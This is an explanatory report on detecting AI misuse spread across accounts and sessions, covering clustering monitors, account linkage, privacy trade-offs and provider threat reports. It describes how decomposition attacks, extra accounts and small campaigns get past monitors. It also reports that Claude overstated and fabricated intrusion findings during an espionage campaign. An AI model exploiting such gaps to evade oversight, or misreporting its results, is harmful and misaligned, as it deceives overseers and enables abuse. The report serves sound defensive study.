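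### Clustering after the fact

A provider that doesn't need an answer within seconds can cluster a large sample of traffic all at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this. A language model first notes features of each conversation, such as its language and the task the user wants done. Clio embeds one of these descriptions, usually the topic or task, and groups the embeddings with *k*-means, a standard clustering method. This starts with *k* centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The aim is to make

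Σᵢ ‖*eᵢ* − *c*₍ᵢ₎‖²

as small as possible, where *eᵢ* is the embedding of conversation *i* and *c*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. A model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. Clio also sorts the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen groups and work down to thousands.

Because *k*-means compares conversations with cluster centres instead of with each other, it takes far fewer than *dN*² operations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, which is cheap enough to repeat regularly but not for every new message. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that Clio sorts topics well, but gives little evidence of how many coordinated campaigns it would find.

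In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic removed them for coordinated abuse although no single conversation broke its rules. Staff investigated the accounts before the removal, because Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. A mistaken cluster therefore takes some staff time and intrudes on the people whose chats staff read, while a mistake by the online monitor means a harmless request is refused. Investigating first also causes delay, and the assistant has already given its answers by the time an analyst opens the cluster.

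Clio is also poorly suited to small campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it finds patterns only across many conversations and can miss a single case of extreme misuse. A campaign of five conversations among 100,000 would probably end up in a large cluster on some ordinary subject. The online monitor should do better with small campaigns, because it ranks the records in each cluster by suspicion and a few of them are enough to start a review.

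Clustering can also reduce wrong flags. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with a language model's rating of how worrying the cluster was. They found groups of harmless conversations that the classifiers tended to flag, including advice on CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If many of the 14,700 wrong flags fell into a few such groups, a provider could deal with them together.

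### Searching without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence that works across users. It ignores accounts and compares each request with every earlier request in its memory, using two embedding models. The researchers trained one model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when their subjects differ. They used harmless requests only as examples that the model should place harmful requests away from. They left the other model unchanged and use it to recognise near-repeats.

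TwinGate gives a request that nearly repeats an earlier one the same verdict as before. It blocks any other request that the trained model places close enough to at least one earlier request. The first part of a harmful task usually gets through because there is nothing yet to match it with. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring three matches instead of one would cut the share of harmful goals detected from 77% to 51%.

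In the main test, TwinGate blocked at least one request for more than 76% of harmful goals, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That second figure is not directly comparable to the online monitor's 1.47%, because TwinGate's rate is per request and the online monitor's is per conversation. If a conversation has ten requests, each with an independent 0.2% chance of a wrong flag, about 2% of harmless conversations would contain at least one. The two systems also faced different attacks and different harmless traffic, so their results do not show which is better.

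TwinGate shows that comparing a request with all earlier ones can be fast enough for live use. It handled more than 1,700 requests a second and answered 99% of them within 300 milliseconds. Searches stayed fast with up to six million stored requests on a single graphics processor. The case against reclustering all traffic for every request still holds, but a direct search is more practical than the formulas for the required computation suggest.

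The drawback is that it has to store a lot of history. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate in the storage test, six million requests cover only 100 minutes. Linking activity over several days would take more hardware or a compressed history. When the researchers merged similar old records, performance remained good with storage for only a quarter of the traffic.

### What similar content can show

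Ordinary embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, but the parts of a campaign may have only their purpose in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, resale sites and photos for online listings. A search by topic would separate these questions and group them with those of concert organisers, hobby printers and people selling old clothes.

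The researchers trained a small embedding model on groups of requests from the same task. They hid parts of split tasks among 50,000 real chatbot messages and checked whether the closest match to each part came from the same task. The figures below use single messages from unrelated conversations as the background.

| Background | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ordinary messages | 88.2% | 95.7% |
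| The same, plus parts of 24 other tasks | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| The same, plus five look-alikes with other goals per request | 69.7% | 77.2% |

A handful of requests that sounded alike but served other goals caused more errors than the volume of ordinary traffic. Harmful requests were especially hard to match. When the background included both the other tasks and the look-alikes, the five models in the test found a correct closest match for 51% to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

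The harmless traffic used to test the online monitor consisted of coding and web sessions. It probably included few requests from professional security testers, whose legitimate work can look like an attack. A provider with many such customers should expect a higher rate of false flags than the test measured.

Finding the right records doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Liao and colleagues gave a language model each request and its closest matches, and asked it to judge whether they served a harmful task. Qwen3-8B recognised 52% of the harmful cases with one match and 74% with five. When the researchers supplied five requests known to come from the same task, the figure rose only to 77%, so most of the remaining misses were failures to understand the requests' combined purpose. The model can also wrongly flag innocent people if the search groups their unrelated questions and together they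 look like a plan.

Similar content is also not proof that one actor is behind several accounts. Suppose three accounts ask for X, Y and Z respectively. They might belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the messages, times and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor that works only from those records has to treat them the same way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally, and the proof also covers anything a provider might compute from the records, including embeddings and the assistant's replies.

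They also tested recognising a request's content separately from recognising its purpose. Their benchmark contains 91 harmful programming tasks, along with harmless requests for the same pieces of code. Most of the scoring methods they tried, including one modelled on the online monitor, were very good at separating requests for these pieces from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. When the same methods had to separate the attackers' requests from harmless requests for the same code, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

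Sun, Zhao and colleagues built the harmless requests to match the harmful ones, so their benchmark is close to the worst case. Real attackers may leave more clues in what they write. But better embeddings would not have solved the problem in this benchmark. A hypothetical monitor that knew which answers would reach the same person could have stopped every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

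In the rental fraud, the guests' names link accounts B and C. A recurring name is much stronger evidence than a shared subject, since thousands of landlords write about deposits but few write to the same seven guests. An embedding of the whole conversation might barely reflect those names, so an investigator would do better to search for them directly. A match would connect the two accounts to one scheme but would not show that different people hold them.

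## Linking accounts to people, and what it costs in privacy

Shared content can tie several accounts to one scheme. An investigator also has to compare details such as payment cards, devices and network addresses to find out whether one person holds two of the accounts. Few of these details are conclusive alone, since couples share cards and a university may send thousands of people's traffic through one network address. The standard way to combine such partial evidence is the Fellegi–Sunter model, published in 1969.

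### How evidence adds up

The model starts from a prior, which is the chance that two records belong together before anyone compares them. It then needs two probabilities for each field, as Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free linkage program, explains. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees if the records do belong together. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees if they don't. The ratio *m*/*u* is the field's likelihood ratio, and each agreeing field multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

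odds of a match = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

Suppose a provider bans an account whose holder has exactly one other account, somewhere among a million. The prior odds for any particular account are then about one in a million. The provider finds an account that agrees with the banned one in two fields (all the figures here are invented):

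- Both use the same language and time zone. This is true of 90% of pairs held by one person and 1% of unrelated pairs, so the ratio is 90.
- Both have used the same network address in the past month. This is true of 60% of pairs held by one person and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, so the ratio is 6,000.

The odds of a link are 1/1,000,000 × 90 × 6,000 = 0.54, a probability of 0.54/1.54, or 35%. The two matches multiply the odds by 540,000, but the account still probably belongs to someone else.

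Counting accounts gives the same answer. Of a million strangers, 10,000 share the banned account's language and time zone, and on average one of those also shares its network address. The real second account has a 54% chance of matching on both counts (0.9 × 0.6). The provider should therefore expect an average of 0.54 real matches for every stranger who matches.

A field that does not match multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is about 0.4 for the network address. An account with the right language and time zone but a different address would have odds of about one in 28,000.

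The prior matters as much as the evidence. If only one banned person in ten had a second account, the 35% probability would drop to 5%. If instead the provider had to search 1.2 billion accounts rather than a million, about 1,200 strangers would match by chance, and the probability would fall to 0.045%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, which Splink calls a key assumption. Independence is doubtful here, because people who share a network address usually live in the same place and often speak the same language. If every unrelated pair that shared a network address also agreed on language and time zone, that agreement would add no evidence. The probability would be at most 0.6%, and an investigator who multiplied the ratios anyway would overstate it almost sixtyfold.

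Estimating *m* is also harder than in ordinary record linkage. Splink describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality, because typing errors and house moves make a person's records disagree. A banned user who doesn't want the provider to connect their accounts will leave fewer matching details than someone who openly keeps separate work and home accounts. If the provider estimates *m* from people who openly keep two accounts, the model will give too much weight to a banned user's mismatches as evidence of two different people.

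### Wrong links and missed links

Linking accounts can produce false merges, which group the accounts of different people and can make three strangers look like one actor. It can also produce false splits, which leave one person's accounts in separate groups. If an actor requests the three parts of a harmful task from three different accounts, a false split means that no group contains all three parts.

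A stricter rule produces fewer false merges and more false splits. The table continues the example and adds a third field, the device model and browser version, which agrees for 50% of account pairs held by one person and for one in 1,000 unrelated pairs. The table assumes the fields are independent.

| Fields that must agree | Strangers linked to a banned account | Chance of linking the real second account | Share of links that are correct |
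|---|---|---|---|
| Language and time zone | 10,000 | 90% | 0.009% |
| Network address | 100 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Both of these | 1 | 54% | 35% |
| Both, plus device and browser | 0.001 | 27% | 99.6% |

The strictest rule almost never links accounts belonging to different people, but it misses a person's second account 73% of the time. Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule uses two thresholds: it links pairs above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends the rest to a person for review. For any chosen limits on false links and missed links, it sends as few pairs as possible to review. A reviewer matching hospital records compares spellings and dates of birth, but a reviewer matching assistant accounts may have to read someone's chats.

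Errors can also spread. Linkage software often joins matched pairs into groups, so if account A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. If each link is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the two ends of a ten-link chain belong to the same person only about 35% of the time.

In the worst case, chains of links join most of the customer base. If the provider applied the two-field rule to every account, not just to banned ones, a million accounts would have an average of one false link each. If these links fell at random, one giant group would begin to form once the number of accounts passed a million. At two million, each account would have two false links on average, and the giant group would contain about 80% of all accounts. In practice, false links tend to stay within households, offices and student residences,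 so the more likely result is many groups of people who live or work together.

The provider can require a new account to match most members of a group before adding it, but this rule also splits real groups. In the rental fraud, a shared card links A to B, and the guests' names link B to C. A rule that required C to share a card with A or B would leave C out. Joining all three accounts correctly identifies the campaign, but a reviewer who concluded that one person held all three would be wrong, because C belongs to someone else. The provider therefore needs to record whether each link indicates the same person or only the same scheme.

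### The two accounts of the Tumbler Ridge attacker

A false split came to light after a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system detected it and a person reviewed it. The company's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter on 26 February that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban for violent activity, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

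A monitor that judged the second account only by its own history would not have known about the ban. O'Leary does not explain how the name led to the account, so it is unclear whether OpenAI lacked the evidence to link the two accounts earlier or had it but did not compare them.

Reports also disagree about when the second account began. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes it as a way around the ban, and AFP's *OpenAI facing 'waves' of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026) says she reportedly opened it after OpenAI shut down the first. But Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that it stayed active after the ban.

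Figures from OpenAI's defence suggest that the second account may have existed before OpenAI banned the first in June. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company's lawyers told a court in November that use of the account averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day after that. Because the count continues unbroken past the ban, it must include the second account. If it covers only the second account, that account was already open five months before the ban, and a system that looked only for new sign-ups could easily have missed it.

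The message totals are hard to compare for a similar reason. OpenAI's lawyers said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The provincial government and the school district said that sealing the full history would hide more than 29,000 messages. The lower figure may include only her prompts, while the higher figure also includes the replies. Or the lower figure may cover only one of her accounts, while the higher figure covers both.

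In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and regularly review the thresholds its automated systems use for potential violence. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that after a serious violation, the company may also ban the user's other accounts and tries to detect and stop new ones. Neither document gives figures for how many second accounts OpenAI finds or how often it mistakenly links a stranger's account to a violator, so outsiders cannot judge how much the detection has improved.

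Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI told banned users they could open a new account straight away, AFP reported. If that is true, opening a new account after a ban would be weak evidence of a person's intentions, because many people would have been following the company's advice. OpenAI would then have to pick out the few dangerous people who returned from a large group of ordinary users who did the same.

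### One API key, many people

Among business customers, the mismatch is usually that several people share one account, rather than that one person has several. If three users of the same app ask for X, Y and Z respectively, the provider may see one customer asking for all three. This falsely merges the users before anyone tries to link accounts.

When an AI provider cuts off an organisation's account, one person's requests could shut out thousands of others who use the same app. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, explains that the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and currently restricts users mainly for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue beyond a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the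 model.

Developers can attach a code called a safety identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against that user alone. OpenAI can delay the start of a reply while it runs more checks, or block the identifier if it is confident of a violation. According to the guide, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so it cannot directly undo a mistaken block.

The identifier is only as reliable as the developer's login system. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A small software company therefore faces the same linkage problem that OpenAI failed to solve in the Tumbler Ridge case, usually with less data. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead. If the app issues a new ID at every visit, one person who visits ten times will look like ten people.

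Some developers reach the models through an intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that passes end-user identifiers on to providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each provider can then tell apart the users whose requests it receives, but it still doesn't see what the same user asked another provider.

Hashing an email address protects privacy less than it seems to. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches, and OpenAI holds the addresses of ChatGPT's account holders. Developers can avoid this problem by hashing an internal user number instead, because the number means nothing outside the app. But then the provider can't tell when one person uses two apps, which makes false splits more likely.

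### Evidence from outside the log

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. John Douceur, who described the problem in 2002, showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot in practice stop one party from presenting several. An AI provider can act as that authority for its own service, but only by checking something that, unlike an email address, is hard for one person to have more than one of.

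Sun and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request records alone cannot show whether separate accounts pool their answers, so other evidence is needed. A cheated guest may complain, another company may share what it knows, or the police may name a suspect, as they did in Tumbler Ridge. These leads usually arrive after the harm, whereas verifying identity, such as by checking a passport against a photograph, works earlier. It makes the model's *u* for that field, the probability that two different people match on it, almost zero, so a single match outweighs even a very low prior probability that the accounts belong to the same person.

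Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. They exclude people without valid papers, among them many refugees and homeless people. If a bank card serves as proof, the checks also exclude people without a bank account. Other people have papers but good reason not to show them, such as those planning to leave a violent partner or dissidents whose government might obtain the records. Charging for accounts would also burden legitimate users. A $10 fee would cost an actor with three accounts $30, while ten million ordinary users would pay $100 million between them.

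Verification also doesn't show who is pooling answers or who is actually using an account. Three friends with genuine passports can each ask for one part of a task, and someone with a stolen login appears under the victim's verified name. In the rental fraud, verification would have shown that one person held accounts A and B, but not that this person was working with the holder of account C.

One compromise is to ask users to prove who they are and why they need access only where the potential harm is greatest. OpenAI, for example, runs a special access programme for life-science customers who need a less restricted version of its services. Most people can then ask for recipes without identifying themselves, and the burden of proof falls on a smaller group that can more easily meet it. This does little against a harmful task split into ordinary-looking requests, because those requests require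 no proof.

### How long the records last

A provider can link two accounts only if it still has records of both. Retention periods at OpenAI and Anthropic vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic set the newest one when it extended retention to five years for users who do not opt out of having their chats used for training, according to Field's article in The Verge, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

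| Record | Retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API logs, by default | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic consumer chats, if the user does not opt out of training | Five years |
| Anthropic chats flagged as violations | Up to two years |
| Anthropic's monitor scores for flagged chats | Up to seven years |
| Business customers with zero data retention | No prompts or replies after processing |

An actor might ask for X in January, Y in March and Z in May. If they used OpenAI's API under its default settings, OpenAI would have deleted the text about X before the request for Y arrived. If they used a consumer account at Anthropic and had not opted out of training, Anthropic would still have all three requests. The five-year period depends on the user's choice about training, not on how risky their requests are. An innocent user who leaves the training setting on can therefore have a longer record than someone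 whose chats Anthropic flagged.

A provider could delete the text early and keep only the fields it needs for linking, such as a scrambled card number. It might still recognise a returning user, but it could no longer check what the accounts had done together. In the rental fraud, it would know that one person paid for A and B but would have no guests' names to connect them with C.

Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements from Clio, its system for clustering conversations, even when it runs Clio for safety investigations. A campaign inside one of these organisations would not appear in any cluster.

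### What Clio hides, and when

Clio is the best-documented attempt to study usage without exposing individual users. When Anthropic uses it for general research, it applies four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that writes the cluster's title and summary has the same instructions to leave out private information.
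4. Another model reads the finished summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include a summary that identifies a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff, even if it names nobody. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees have no access to raw conversations when Clio runs in this way.

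The second layer would remove the four-account rental fraud and most other small campaigns, so Anthropic changes the settings for safety work. It switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results. The version of Clio that finds coordinated accounts is therefore much less private than the version Anthropic uses to report what people ask about, and readers should judge the privacy of each separately.

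Anthropic has since opened the research version to outsiders under a new name, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic left out all Team, Enterprise and API data, and its staff checked every cluster by hand before sharing it, according to the company's appendix on the pilot. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the results.

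The privacy protections made the research less reliable. Claude sorts the conversations by answering questions that the researchers write, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Anthropic acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations themselves. For the same reason, a safety team that worked only from clusters could not tell whether a worrying cluster title described a real campaign.

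The protections can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats it targeted, with almost no wrong answers. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be in practice, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The pilot's auditors could not re-identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who could both insert conversations and read the published results. Their experiment shows that removing names and grouping chats does not guarantee privacy, though it is not evidence that anyone has attacked the live system this way.

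They argue for formal protection instead. The usual form is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's records can change what a system publishes. For every possible output,

chance with the person's records ≤ *e*^ε × chance without them,

and the same has to hold with the two chances swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At an ε of 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the chance of any output by at most about 11%. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees but found them difficult to apply to written summaries.

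Even if they could apply them, the guarantee would limit what a safety team could find. For a campaign run from *k* accounts, the definition implies

recall ≤ *e*^(*k*ε) × false-positive rate,

where the false-positive rate is the chance of an alarm when there is no such campaign. With four accounts, an ε of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can be at most about 1.5%, so the alarm would be nearly useless. This holds however good the detection method is. An ε of 1 would raise the ceiling to about 55%, but then one person's records could change the chance of an output by a factor of 2.7. With 100 accounts, there is no practical ceiling even at 0.1. Strong formal privacy is therefore compatible with finding large campaigns, and rules out reliable detection of small ones.

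### The objection to linking, and the reply

Linking accounts raises a civil-liberties objection because it can reveal what people have chosen to keep separate. Someone may use one account at work and another to ask about an illness, a divorce or their sexuality. This is a reasonable precaution, and a provider that links the accounts undoes it even if it never acts on what it finds. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that tools like Clio could be misused against privacy or civil liberties, and that some users may find them invasive. They cite strict access controls, limits on the data collected and the lack of support for analysis by location as safeguards.

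A court can demand a company's records even if the company restricts access to them internally. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was disproportionate and gave too little weight to users' privacy. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist giving evidence to its opponents, but the users whose conversations were in the logs were not parties to the case and had little say in it.

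On 3 December 2026, a US judge ordered that the Tumbler Ridge logs be released to the public, not just to the court, with narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited privacy law in British Columbia, but the judge found the reference vague and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The company also cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but the judge was not persuaded that it covers ChatGPT, according to Global News. The case is unusual because the user is dead and the lawsuits are about these conversations, but it still suggests that people should not assume their chats have the same legal protection as their email.

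OpenAI replies that some dangers show only over time or across conversations, and that automated systems often misread intent. A reviewer who can see the surrounding messages and earlier behaviour can also clear someone whom a monitor flagged by mistake. The company says that reviewers have limited access, work under confidentiality rules and hear appeals against bans. In the Tumbler Ridge case, linking the accounts would at least have let OpenAI ban the second one too, though nobody can say whether that would have changed what followed.

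Data-protection law allows linkage but limits how far a provider can take it. In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy laws. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that the company had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data and has now committed to a formal retention policy. The findings concern the training of early models, not safety monitoring, but one of the principles behind them is relevant to linkage. Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI* explains that companies must be able to show that their collection and use of personal information is necessary and proportionate.

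It is still unsettled how regulators would apply that principle to a provider's search for second accounts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has demanded documents from OpenAI in an investigation linked to the shooting. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the demand, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

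Whether a search is proportionate depends heavily on where it starts. Comparing every pair among a million accounts means about 500 billion comparisons, and the two-field rule from the earlier example would link about 500,000 pairs of strangers. A search that started from one banned account would link it to one stranger on average. If the provider banned 10,000 people, each with one other account, the rule would find 5,400 of those second accounts. It would also link about 10,000 strangers, and staff who read every linked account would open their chats too. Also requiring the third field would cut the number of strangers to about 10 and the number of second accounts found to 2,700. A provider could defend the stricter search much more easily under a test of necessity, but it would miss nearly three quarters of the people it was looking for.

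## What uncovered abuse campaigns show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. These reports are the best public evidence of how investigators link records in practice. In four campaigns disclosed between November 2025 and October 2026, the evidence came from varied sources, including separate sessions, pools of false accounts, websites outside the provider's logs, and progress reports that the operators wrote about themselves.

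### An espionage operation split into small jobs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though its full report does not give the evidence for this.

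People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Their software divided the rest of the work into small technical jobs for Claude Code, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and real testers send much the same requests. The attackers' software tracked the whole operation and combined the results from many sessions, so Claude received the jobs without the overall plan.

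Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they found them. In effect, they had to reconstruct from separate sessions the information that the attackers' software already held. Anthropic does not say which records it joined or how many accounts it banned, so it is unclear whether the session histories were enough or whether investigators also used payment details, network addresses or outside tips. It does say that the pace peaked at several operations per second, which a monitor that reads one exchange at a time cannot detect.

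Anthropic counted by target and confirmed successful intrusions at "a handful" of the roughly 30. An investigator who counted the successes Claude reported in the log would have overestimated the harm, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

Counting suspicious techniques on each account would not have singled out this group either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of banned accounts, gave it a risk score of 100 out of 100. The group had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, against a median of 16, but several low-risk actors had used more than 30. The group stood out because its software chained the steps together with little human help.

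### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude covertly and without permission. It attributes the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and counts more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

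The requests covered tasks such as software engineering, with a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A student might ask for the same thing. One such answer does Anthropic no noticeable harm, but millions can help train a competing model.

The report also mentions more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the campaign's peak, when traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 860 exchanges per account per day. Dividing the 151 million exchanges by 3,500 would not give a valid total per account, because the two figures cover different periods.

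Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts for the three months. One pool had nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned it, the operators moved their traffic to a second pool. In an earlier letter, described in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's operators between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. If 25,000 were also the total for May to July, the average would be about 6,000 exchanges per account, a seventh of the naive figure.

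The two disclosures overlap. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges came before 6 June. The other 122 million or more would have come in the last eight weeks, an average of at least 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had missed or left out in June.

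Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate similar rates for three other labs. The last column assumes that every account was active throughout the period.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
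| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |

The average ChatGPT user in 2025 sent about three messages a day, so six a day would hardly stand out. Moonshot's accounts may have been busier, because Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, and some of the rest may have gone through these accounts. Even so, a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would catch only the campaigns in the last two rows, along with many developers who use coding agents. An actor can also stay below any such limit by opening more accounts. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account over the whole campaign.

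Anthropic's investigators therefore start from what the accounts have in common. They use metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts run by proxy services, which resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They then try to attribute the traffic to an organisation so they can act against all of its accounts together.

Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services had several customers. Attributing all traffic on these accounts to Alibaba would inflate its total, and Anthropic does not explain how it divided the traffic.

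The harm is also less certain than the volume. Anthropic says that the answers helped to train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, but does not say how much they improved the models. It cites its own research, in which distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large effect on Qwen plausible, but its size would depend on how good Qwen would have been without Claude's answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and is reporting harm to itself.

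Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter or the September report, according to Euronext and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who attributes the June allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and notes that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, another lab Anthropic accused in September. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method, so the dispute is mainly about permission and the use of false identities.

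### Customers who did not know they were using Claude

Some of the labs' requests came from ordinary customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, while they believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests from users of certain coding tools. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

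Each relayed exchange involves three parties: the customer who wrote the question, the lab that passed it on and the proxy service that opened the account. The customer is asking a real question and has done nothing wrong, so even a perfect review of the prompt would find no fault with it. The evidence of the relay is in the accounts and the traffic between the companies.

The customers were among the people harmed. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and one engineer unknowingly exposed working login details for several large Chinese companies. Anthropic had to examine these conversations to describe them, so the investigation, like the relay, reduced the privacy of the people in them, many of whom had never signed up for Anthropic's service.

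A relayed exchange can also be harmful in itself. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage that tracked a single person. A reviewer would need the traffic pattern to detect the distillation, and might need to read the conversation to notice the surveillance. The exchange belongs in both categories, so adding up harmful exchanges across categories would count it twice.

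### Seventy news sites run from one account

Anthropic traced an influence network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network looked scattered from outside, but Anthropic could see in its own logs that the operators used a single Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them.

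A typical request asked Claude to rewrite a news story for a particular audience, in a fixed format and length. Newspapers and marketing firms do this every day. The deception is clearer when the requests are compared, because the operators had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different readers. Grouping requests by account would have been enough to notice this.

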